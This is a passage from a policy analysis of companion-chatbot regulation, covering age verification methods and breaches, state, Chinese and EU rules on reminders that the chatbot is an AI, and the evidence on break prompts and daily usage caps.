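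The errors are larger for some groups than for others. NIST's 2024 study found that they were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. The agency groups its results by region of birth, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. Australia tested more than 60 age assurance products in a national trial, which concluded in 2025 that such checks could be private and effective. But a Guardian analysis of the trial's data, cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, showed lower accuracy for Indigenous and South-East Asian people. Adults in these groups may repeatedly have to show documents to services that accept a selfie from other people.

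People evade facial age estimation by showing the camera a different face. In July 2025, some British users of the chat service Discord passed the check using a character from the video game *Death Stranding*, whose expressions they could control. California's draft would require operators to confirm that the face is a live person's and not a photo, recording, mask or deepfake. That would stop people from using a video game character, but not from having someone older, such as a brother, take the check for them.

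### Identity documents and cryptographic proofs

An identity document establishes a person's age almost exactly if it is genuine and belongs to them. Persona requires the full name, birth date and photograph to be visible, but lets users cover the identity numbers. Comparing the photograph with a live selfie makes it harder to use someone else's passport. The method does not work for people without a suitable document, and a good forgery can defeat it.

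A larger drawback is that attackers can steal the documents from whoever receives them. In October 2025 Discord said that attackers had accessed ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The attackers got in through a customer-support contractor. Three months earlier, attackers took about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they date. Tea had collected the images to verify its members.

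The Discord breach points to a problem with treating documents as a rare last resort. Even if most users pass a milder check, operators use appeals to collect documents from everyone the check got wrong. California's draft requires operators to offer an appeal, and a fair system almost certainly needs one. Appeals may also concentrate data in a few companies. Biometric Update notes that Persona also checks ages for Roblox, Substack and Reddit.

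Cryptographic proofs could avoid much of this. A body that already knows a person's birth date, such as a government office or a bank, issues a digitally signed credential, which the person keeps on their phone. When a chatbot's operator needs proof of age, the phone performs a calculation on the credential and sends the result. The operator can then confirm that the phone holds a validly signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago, without learning the date or the person's name. The California and Colorado drafts both accept this method, called a zero-knowledge proof.

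An anonymous proof of age is only as accurate as the issuer's records, and it excludes people who have no credential. It is also easy to lend. Because the proof doesn't identify its user, an operator may not notice that a whole class of teenagers is using one adult's phone to pass the check. Issuers can tie a credential to one device or limit how often it works, but limits that require someone to track its use make it somewhat less anonymous.

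### What happened when governments and companies imposed checks

The largest tests so far concern pornography and social media. Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance since July 25, 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, reported that the number of people using virtual private networks (VPNs) daily, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose from about 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in August. By November it had fallen to about 900,000. Pornhub's owner said its British traffic had dropped by 77%.

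The age checks clearly changed behaviour, but these figures can't show how many children they kept out. Many of the VPN users were presumably adults who didn't want to link their identity to pornography. Some of Pornhub's lost visitors may have stopped watching, while others used a VPN or moved to sites that ignored the law.

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 10, 2025. By mid-January 2026, the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, a large number for a country of Australia's size. This shows that platforms can find many young users when the law requires it. However, one child can have several accounts, and the figure doesn't count the children who opened new accounts or went undetected.

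Character.AI announced its own ban on October 29, 2025. It said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. It said it would identify minors using its own age model together with Persona. The company had said that under-18s were less than 10% of its users, but that figure relied on self-reported ages, so it was a poor baseline for judging the ban.

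When a service excludes minors, their protection depends entirely on the age check. If Character.AI's check missed minors as often as OpenAI's reportedly did, about one in eight of the teenagers it meant to exclude would still be chatting, and the company would treat them as adults. A service that admits children can keep some protections for every user in case it misjudges someone's age. Exclusion also doesn't protect a teenager who moves to a companion app with weaker checks, or to a downloadable model that runs on a home computer with no operator.

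VPNs also complicate state laws, because they can make a teenager in Buffalo appear to be in Ohio. New York's law depends on where the user physically is, so the operator still has a duty to that teenager but can't tell that it does. California's draft requires operators to consider any location data they already collect for purposes such as marketing, which would make it hard for a company that sells advertising based on users' locations to claim it didn't know where a user was.

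### The choice in Adam's Law

Under Adam's Law, an operator can either protect every user as a child or determine users' ages. An operator that determines ages starts with the age signal provided under the Digital Age Assurance Act. If the signal can't establish a user's age, as is the case for many browser users, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The state's draft age rules would define that standard. They are due by January 1, 2027, but the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) page still lists them as under review. Operators may therefore have to meet the standard before the rules are final.

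Treating every user as a child spares adults an age check but gives them a restricted product. By default, the chatbot would have no persistent memory, send no push notifications, and stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. An adult has no parent to change these settings, and the text on GovBuddy forbids the operator from changing them unless it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. A user's own claim to be an adult would probably not be enough, so an adult who declines an age check could keep using the chatbot only with the child settings.

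In practice, the age signal should spare many adults these restrictions. An operator that receives a signal of 18 or over knows enough to unlock the settings without any action by the user. The restrictions would fall mainly on adults who use a browser or whose devices don't yet send a signal.

Treating every user as a child suits some products much better than others. A homework helper might lose little by doing this. A romance app could hardly do so, because it would have to take reasonable measures to avoid expressing romantic interest in any user. General assistants fall in between, because many adults value memory and some work with a chatbot for more than two hours a day. Operators of these assistants will probably determine users' ages where they can and give everyone else the child's version, much as OpenAI already does.

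### How Colorado and New York differ

Colorado doesn't offer this choice, because its Chatbot Safety Act requires operators to estimate users' ages. Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 29, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* explains that the main duties start on January 1, 2027. The table compares Colorado's requirement with those of the other two states, using the August draft of Colorado's rules and the May draft of California's.

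| | California | Colorado | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the operator must establish age | Unless it protects everyone as a child | In every case | Before offering the restricted features |
| User claims to be an adult | Not enough, unless it comes through the device's signal | Not enough alone | Not enough |
| Government ID | Cannot be the only method | Cannot be the only method | At least one method must avoid it or keep the user anonymous to the operator |
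| Inconclusive result | Does not count as adult | Does not count as adult | Not addressed |
| Data collected for the check | Delete once no longer needed to comply | Delete after the minimum time needed | Delete immediately after the attempt |

Colorado's draft covers what happens after sign-up in the most detail. An operator must reassess a user's age when new evidence appears, including in conversations. The draft's examples are a direct statement that the user is a minor, repeated talk about high school, and consistently describing exchanges with a parent from the child's perspective. These rules would make it much harder for a company to argue, as it might under SB 243, that it didn't know a user's age because no employee had read the chats.

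This protection reduces users' privacy, because an operator can only notice that a user keeps mentioning tenth grade by analysing conversations for signs of age, including adults' conversations. The draft also limits operators to collecting the data they need for age assurance, but it doesn't explain how much analysis of intimate conversations that permits. The signs are also ambiguous, since a teacher may talk about high school constantly and an adult may describe childhood arguments with a parent in detail. They are therefore better grounds for a further check than for a final decision.

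New York requires operators to offer more than one method of establishing age. LaCasse says one must work without government identification, but the New York State Senate text also accepts a method that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. An outside company could therefore inspect a passport and send the operator only a yes or no. The operator would not see the passport, but a breach at the outside company could still expose the user's information.

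These requirements apply until the state's own age assurance rules take effect, either for chatbots or under its social media law. Biometric Update reports that the proposed social media rules set minimum rates for accuracy and for detecting evasion. Operators would be easier to hold to account under binding minimums than under California's draft, which gives its figures only as an example.

New York has the strictest deletion rule. Operators may use information collected for an age check only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires otherwise. Persona currently deletes ChatGPT users' images within seven days, which would probably be too slow. Immediate deletion would have greatly reduced what the attackers could take from Discord, although it makes it harder to find out later why a check went wrong. The rule would also do little about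 behavioural prediction, because operators that infer age from ordinary chats didn't collect those chats for an age check and probably wouldn't have to delete them.

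## Telling users they are talking to an AI

When an operator knows that a user is a minor, several state laws require more frequent reminders that the chatbot is an AI. Many of these laws also require reminders for adults. The reminders are probably the easiest protection in these laws to implement, since they need little more than a line of text and a timer.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI can serve two purposes. One is to correct the false belief that a person is typing the replies, which takes one clear statement and an honest answer whenever the user asks. The other is to weaken the attachment of users who already know the chatbot is software. This is much harder, because the reminder has to change a feeling without giving the user new information.

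For adults, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (State of California, 2025) requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. New York's first law goes further. It requires companies to tell users at least every three hours that the companion is not human and "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026).

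New York's wording also addresses a belief somewhere between the two. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, told a local radio station that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is slightly sentient (Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*). Some companions encourage this feeling. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that frequently expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a woman to reassure him of her love, which she did. She would already have known that he wasn't human, but she might have learned from a notice that he had no feelings to hurt. That might also have been much more painful to read than a reminder that he wasn't human.

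### Timing, placement, wording and voice

An operator can show a notice before the first message, at fixed intervals, or when something in the conversation calls for it. The notice can be a card shown before the chat, a permanent label or a pop-up. A permanent label doesn't interrupt anyone, but users may stop noticing it. A pop-up that the user has to close is harder to miss but more annoying.

The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, recommends placing the notice near the box where the user types. It says that a disclosure found only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor are vague words such as "assistant" or purely technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs". If children may use the chatbot, they have to be able to understand the notice.

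American chatbot laws leave more of the notice's design to the operator. SB 243 requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice without specifying how large it must be or how long it must stay on the screen. California's rules for social media warning labels are much more specific. According to Mondaq's *California enacts landmark age verification*, the first warning must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds, unless the user closes it.

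The hardest choice is whether the notice should come from the system or from the character. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects ways to make a chatbot's text less humanlike, including having the model add "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". In a romance app, the user's virtual boyfriend would say this. Ma and colleagues describe Character.AI users as both performers and directors of their role-play, so these users could easily take such a line as part of the story or as bad acting.

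A character that suddenly drops its persona can also upset people. Laestadius told Kokal that users in her research on Replika found it especially distressing when the chatbot behaved erratically or broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal. This evidence is about malfunctioning characters, not notices, but it is a reason to keep the notice outside the dialogue. A system notice that looks different from the character's messages is probably the safer default.

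When a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, however, the chatbot has to answer honestly in the reply itself. The Commission expects chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever users ask or seem confused about it.

A system notice achieves little if the character then contradicts it. Washington's law therefore requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise conflicting with the notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). If the character's next message after the notice says it has been lonely all day, that clearly conflicts with New York's statement about emotion. The conflict with Washington's notice is less clear, because that notice only has to tell users that the chatbot is artificial and not human.

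Making a chatbot's character less humanlike takes more work than adding a notice that it is an AI. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that replies, "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" Removing the suggestion that the chatbot has a self, has emotions and can connect with the user may take separate edits to the pronoun, the expression of empathy and the question.

### How often the laws require a reminder

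The American intervals are either one or three hours. The table combines the state rules listed in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) with those of China and the EU.

| Jurisdiction | Repeat reminders for adults | Repeat reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
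| California (SB 243), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None at fixed intervals | Every three hours |
| China | On signs of excessive dependence | The same, plus periodic "reminders of reality" |
| European Union | No fixed interval, but probably needed for companions | No fixed interval, but probably needed |

Washington's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction and repeated notices during it. Its hourly rule applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors, so an operator of a children's chatbot can't avoid the rule by not asking users their age.

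China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, require extra reminders for users who seem dependent on the AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that operators must tell all users that they are dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the operator must also display pop-ups saying that the content is AI-generated. This spares most users the pop-ups. However, the operator has to work out who is dependent, which is difficult and requires analysing intimate conversations. The pop-ups also go to the people likely to find the message most painful.

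Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The duty falls on the company that provides the chatbot, and the article doesn't explicitly apply to the underlying model. Companies with systems already on the market got extra time, until December 2, to meet a related duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Slovenia's regulator confirms that this delay does not apply to the chatbot notice (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

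The Commission reads the article's exception for obvious cases narrowly, applying it only when an average user would have almost no doubt that they are talking to an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. A chatbot open to the general public usually won't, because its users may include children and others to whom this is less obvious. Even a famous general assistant such as ChatGPT therefore probably has to display a notice.

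The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will be enough in most cases, but that periodic reminders will probably be needed for riskier systems, such as chatbots used by children or people in emotional distress, and AI companions to which users may become attached. It says the duty to disclose is meant to help people make informed decisions and avoid overreliance, so it expects reminders to help with both.

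### Five hours of chat

Fixed reminder intervals can have odd results. If a 15-year-old chats with a companion chatbot for five hours without stopping, a three-hour rule produces one repeat reminder and an hourly rule produces four, not counting the one due at the five-hour mark.

Suppose she spreads the same five hours over six 50-minute chats. If the clock restarts with each chat, neither rule requires a repeat notice, because no chat lasts an hour. If it counts her total use for the day, she gets as many repeats as before.

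| Pattern of use | Repeats under a three-hour rule | Repeats under an hourly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five unbroken hours | 1 | 4 |
| Six 50-minute chats, clock restarts | 0 | 0 |
| Six 50-minute chats, clock runs all day | 1 | 4 |

SB 243 requires reminders "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions", but it doesn't define "continuing". An operator could argue that closing the app ends the interaction, and perhaps that a long enough pause does too. California's social media warning avoids this problem because it is based on three hours of cumulative use. In Washington, the notice at the start of an interaction partly makes up for the gap, since six separate chats could trigger six notices if each counts as a new interaction.

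Many heavy users would never see a three-hour reminder. Ma and colleagues cite research in which users often spent up to two hours a day with these companions, too little to trigger the reminder even if the timer added up the whole day's use. Adam Raine's family says he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. On such a day, a three-hour rule would have repeated the reminder once if the timer added up all his use, and perhaps not at all if it restarted during the day.

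### The argument of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo

In February 2026, Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument.

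Fairly strong evidence suggests that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and that knowing this doesn't stop them from becoming attached. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo studied users who formed long-term friendships and romances with Replika, which its maker clearly advertised as an AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that users gave emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial, and Namvarpour and colleagues found the same among teenagers on Reddit. But most of this evidence comes from people who chose to use a chatbot and could describe the experience, so we can infer much less from it about, for example, someone with dementia who talks to a voice companion.

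People may confide more in a chatbot because it isn't human, since they expect it not to judge them or gossip about them. Confiding in someone tends to deepen attachment. There is evidence for both links, and Nguyen and colleagues describe users who expressed dependency after sharing their problems and receiving support.

The claim that a reminder would start this chain is conjecture, and it fits awkwardly with the first step. If a reminder can't weaken an attachment because it only tells users what they already know, it is hard to see why it would make them confide more. It might do so by bringing the chatbot's discretion to mind, but that would mean reminders can affect people who already know the facts, as supporters of reminders say.

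The third step is that a reminder could deepen the distress of an isolated user. Campos-Castillo cites research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. One user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues felt really sad to be venting to an AI because it seemed there was "no one else". This is good evidence that knowing a chatbot isn't human can hurt. It seems plausible that a reminder would make the hurt worse, but nobody has measured whether it does.

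The most serious and most speculative risk they raise is that telling a vulnerable person their companion isn't real in this world could encourage them to try to join it in another. Campos-Castillo notes that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. In her interview with Higley, she adds that two teenagers who died had written a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to alternate realities. She doesn't say that a reminder played any part in these deaths, and she acknowledges that other stress and mental health struggles might explain both the chatbot use and the interest in shifting.

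Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't object to telling users that they are talking to an AI. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about what it is, and that the law should prohibit marketing that makes this unclear. She and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when reminders help and when operators should pause them.

### The case for reminders

New York's lawmakers explained their reasoning in May 2025, nine months before the article appeared. Assembly member Alex Bores worried that people react to an AI companion "as if you were talking to a human". A reminder, he said, "interrupts that process of, in some cases, developing feelings and emotional attachment" (WSKG (2025)). BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reports that lawmakers were responding to cases of minors who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

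This answers the objection that users already know they are talking to an AI. Bores's argument requires only that they lose sight of this during a long conversation, as people who cry at a film lose sight of the fact that it is fiction. A reminder could then work by bringing the fact back to mind. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in such notices, so researchers in the field don't all share the view of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

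But if the interruption is what helps, the wording may hardly matter. A message suggesting a walk would interrupt the conversation just as well, without telling a lonely person that their friend isn't real. Bores's argument therefore supports break prompts at least as much as it supports AI disclosure reminders.

### What experiments have found

No trial has yet tested the repeated reminders that these laws require on people who use a companion chatbot over weeks or months, so both sides are extrapolating from other research.

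In the closest experiment, on political persuasion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Everyone used the same chatbot, but participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first saw no notice. The second saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, both labelling the chatbot as AI. The third also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

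The conversation shifted people's attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. After statistical adjustment, the two groups differed by 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so few had overlooked it. They didn't need it, because between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including those who had seen no notice, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. This was an online study of adults, and the share could well be lower among young children or people talking to a realistic voice. But most adults who type to a chatbot already seem to know that it is an AI.

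The experiment also measured how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, its closest measure to attachment. The AI label made no meaningful difference, but revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions lowered warmth ratings by about five points out of 100. This suggests that a notice has more effect when it tells people something they didn't already know. Companion users, for example, might not know that the operator designed the character to keep them talking, if this is true. But a few minutes with a campaign's chatbot are very different from a ten-month relationship, and nobody has tried such a notice on companion users.

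Earlier research on AI labels is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which a label made people more cautious, and others in which it often did not affect experienced users. In customer service, knowing that the agent was a chatbot did not necessarily make it seem less helpful or less socially present. Evidence is also limited for proposals to make the chatbot's own words less humanlike. Cheng and colleagues found 11 papers proposing such changes, but only five tested whether they worked.

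Trials of companion chatbots have tested questions other than disclosure. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Among Replika users, people with a stronger wish to connect saw it as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their interactions with other people.

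This lends some support to the case for reminders, because it suggests that seeing a chatbot as humanlike matters. But the researchers randomised who used Replika, not how humanlike it seemed, so something else about these users might explain the link. A user can also find a chatbot very humanlike without thinking it is human, and a notice may not change that impression.

A chatbot's behaviour can affect attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with users raised their distress at separation by about 6 percentage points and their sense of being understood by about 10. It raised reliance and self-disclosure by less than 3 points each. Operators that want to weaken attachment therefore have better evidence for changing the chatbot's behaviour than for adding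 a notice.

### When users stop noticing

A reminder that works at first may stop working. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a single conversation and warn that the effect of revealing a chatbot's purpose may fade as people get used to it. Nearly 30% of the participants who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one, which suggests that people may already expect such labels and give them little attention. Studies of computer security warnings have repeatedly found that people give a warning less attention each time it returns, and that changing its appearance slows the decline.

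Users can stop noticing a message they see too often. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises providers to design their notices to avoid it, but rules that require hourly reminders make that difficult. A 15-year-old who chats for five unbroken hours every day would see about 120 repeats a month, and by the second week she would probably be closing them without reading them. She might also become quicker to dismiss similar-looking notices, including one offering help in a crisis.

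Operators can vary the wording and appearance of their reminders, and keep them visually distinct from crisis messages. They also have some freedom over timing, because the state laws set a maximum gap between reminders rather than an exact schedule. According to UW-Milwaukee, the researchers think reminders might do less harm in less emotionally intense conversations. An operator could therefore send one early, while a user is asking for help with an essay, and time the next one from then. But it can't send one late. Even if a user is in distress when the three hours run out, New York's rule requires the operator to tell them that their companion is unable to feel human emotion.

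## Break prompts, session limits and daily caps

A break prompt interrupts a conversation much as an AI disclosure reminder does, and the user can ignore either one. To enforce a break, an operator can impose a daily cap or a session limit, which cuts the user off after a set length of continuous use. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on chatbot users, so most of the evidence comes from phones, video apps, gambling and games.

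### From a usage display to a fixed cut-off

The gentlest tool shows people how long they have been using an app and lets them decide whether to stop. Android Authority's *Your phone can now remind you when you've used an app* (2024) describes a version for Android phones that appears as a small pill-shaped notification at the top of the screen.

A break prompt requires a response, even if only a tap. According to YouTube's *Take a break reminder*, the app pauses the video until the viewer dismisses the message or presses play. The prompt is on by default for 13- to 17-year-olds and off for adults, and viewers of any age can change the setting. OpenAI added break prompts to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers a button to keep chatting. OpenAI didn't announce how long a session must last before the pop-up appears,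 so outsiders can't easily judge the prompt.

Users can also set their own limits. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users of its assistant, Claude, can choose how much daily use triggers a reminder and mark hours they want to keep for something else. They can click past either one, since "neither is a hard lock". The reminder is no more binding than YouTube's, but its advantage is that people chose the limit themselves, probably at a calmer moment.

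A limit that only a parent can lift effectively restricts a child, and Adam's Law relies on such limits. The strongest tool is a fixed cut-off that nobody can lift, such as the two hours a day that Character.AI allowed under-18s in the weeks before it closed open-ended chat to them. Operators can also combine tools. Barclay, in *Popular short video platform Douyin to roll out anti-addiction features*, describes the Chinese video app's plan to alert users after 90 continuous minutes and lock after two hours in a day.

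A parental limit works like a fixed cut-off in some families but not in others. Under the text of Adam's Law on GovBuddy, an operator may not change a child's default settings unless a parent has linked an account. A 16-year-old whose parents never linked one therefore can't get more time, while a friend with permissive parents may have no effective limit, even though the friend isn't necessarily at less risk.

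### California's limits and China's reminders

From July 1, 2027, operators in California must by default stop a child's use after one hour in a "single continuous usage session", and after two hours in a day across all the companion chatbots they control. The law also requires "usage reminders" but, unlike the three-hour rule in SB 243 that it replaces, doesn't specify how often.

The California Assembly's privacy committee described a June version of the session limit that capped a single conversation at an hour, so a child could have avoided it by opening a new chat. The final text closes that loophole, but it doesn't say how long a child must stay away before a new session begins. If an operator lets children back in after a minute, the limit is little more than a break prompt.

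The law also doesn't specify how to count time in a conversation with pauses. Suppose a boy sends a message every ten minutes from six until ten in the evening and does his homework in between. The chatbot is open for four hours, but he may spend less than half an hour reading and typing. He could reach the two-hour cap by eight o'clock if the operator counts open time, but he would stay well under it if the operator counts only active time.

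China's rules on humanlike AI services require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, which almost certainly applies to all users, including adults. In a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 18 covers dependent users and continuous use in separate sentences, and the sentence on continuous use does not mention dependence. The state news agency, Xinhua (2026), also lists the two measures separately. Latham & Watkins, however, list the reminder among the measures for users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction.

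The reminder in China's final rules is a mild measure. It only has to tell users to watch how long they have been chatting, and operators can deliver it as a pop-up or in the dialogue. The December 2025 draft would have required a pop-up suggesting that users pause. Caixin's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) described that draft as requiring "usage limits", but the final rules set no fixed limit for anyone. They do require operators to offer a minors' mode in which families can limit time.

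Another article, which may matter as much as the timer, requires Chinese operators to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. Operators may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there.

### Six 50-minute chats

The 15-year-old in the earlier example chats for five hours in one day, split into six 50-minute chats. She would never see China's reminder, because no chat comes near two hours. California's one-hour session limit wouldn't stop her either, because each chat ends ten minutes before she reaches it.

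Suppose a user wants to chat for five hours in a day, and the chatbot has a two-hour daily cap. Her first two chats use up 100 minutes, so the cap ends the third after 20. She then opens a second company's chatbot, which starts counting from zero, and gets two more hours, so she loses only one of the five hours she wanted.

| Rule | Five unbroken hours | Six 50-minute chats |
|---|---|---|
| China: reminder every two hours | Two reminders | No reminders |
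| California: one-hour session limit | Stops her after an hour, until a new session begins | Never stops her |
| California: two-hour daily cap | Two hours in total | Ends the third chat after 20 minutes |
| The same cap, plus a second company's chatbot | Four hours in total | Four hours in total |

No operator can measure a child's total chatbot use if the child uses chatbots from several companies. A phone's operating system can, because it records the use of every app, but it doesn't record what the child does on a school laptop.

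The cap also counts all conversation equally. A child who spends 90 minutes on chemistry with a general assistant that the law covers has half an hour left that day for anything else, yet the cap would allow the same child two full hours of romantic role-play with a character that should have refused.

### Is time the right thing to limit?

The best-known evidence on time spent with chatbots comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults, with a mean age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence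 on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The regression coefficient was 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a five-point scale, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may well become lonelier and chat more because of it.

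The participants also used the chatbot far less than the laws allow. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, under half of California's session limit. The trial therefore can't show how a second or fourth hour of use affects people. It also included no children.

The trial's randomised comparisons give some reason to doubt that time is the main problem. People given the expressive voice chatted about 40% longer than people given text (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), yet they were less lonely and less dependent after adjustment for time. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything. These effects were small, and the advantages of voice faded among heavier users. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues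 couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who actively use companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. It suggests that longer use matters because it creates more opportunities for problematic use. One of the two groups that scored highest on problematic use was the "Lonely Moderate Users". A time limit strict enough to reach moderate users would also stop many people who are doing fine.

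Later trials, like the one that compared Replika with word games, have tested chatbots against other activities, but not long use against short use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews several. In one, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face. College students given a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students who weren't.

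The benefit of capping chatbot use seems to depend on what users do instead. A teenager probably gains by texting a friend but may lose by watching videos alone. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less human interaction, which fits this account. But a cap only frees time and can't make users spend it with other people. Xinhua cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. Children who feel that way may not call a friend when they reach their limit.

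The time of day may matter as much as the total time spent, as Sewell Setzer's late mornings suggest. Adam's Law caps daily use at two hours but sets no bedtime, so a child could use both hours between one and three in the morning. Quiet hours would address lost sleep more directly than a daily cap does.

The best argument for limiting time is practical. An operator can count minutes without reading anyone's chats, and a regulator can check a one-hour limit with a test account and a clock.

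### Evidence on prompts and self-set limits

The closest comparison for break prompts aimed at teenagers is the default limit of 60 minutes a day that TikTok introduced in 2023 for users under 18. Those aged 13 or over could pass it by entering a passcode. NPR reported in October 2024, from poorly redacted documents in a Kentucky lawsuit, that teenagers' daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107 in TikTok's own tests. ChatGPT's pop-up, which is even easier to dismiss, probably has a similarly small effect. A conversation may also be harder to leave than a video feed, because the chatbot seems to be waiting for an answer.

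Researchers have studied pop-up messages in gambling for longer than in AI chatbots. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two messages that a gambling site showed after 1,000 consecutive games. Players stopped at once in 0.67% of sessions with the plain message, and in 1.39% when the message added that few people play so long and that the odds don't improve with time.

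Better wording doubled the effect, but almost everyone still kept playing. The players were adults with money at stake, and the study counted only those who stopped immediately, so it could have missed people who cut down later. The main lesson for chatbots is about timing, because someone who has played 1,000 games without a pause is unlikely to stop for a message, and a prompt that first appears after two or three hours of chat reaches a similarly committed group.

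Prompts may work better if software chooses when to show them. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that learns when a person is overusing their phone and interrupts them then. In an eight-week field experiment with 71 people, it reduced how often they opened the apps by about 7% to 9%. That is a modest effect in a small group, but it is larger than the effect of TikTok's fixed threshold.

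Limits that people set for themselves have worked best. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and randomly gave some of them a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, browsers and YouTube, a drop of 16%, although nobody paid them to cut down. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, which made the limits somewhat harder to get around.

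This result should carry over to adults who feel they talk to a chatbot too much, if the operator gives them a limit they can't cancel on impulse. Claude's reminders are weaker than such a limit. There is much less reason to expect the same drop from teenagers who don't want to stop and didn't choose the limit.

### Mandatory limits on gaming

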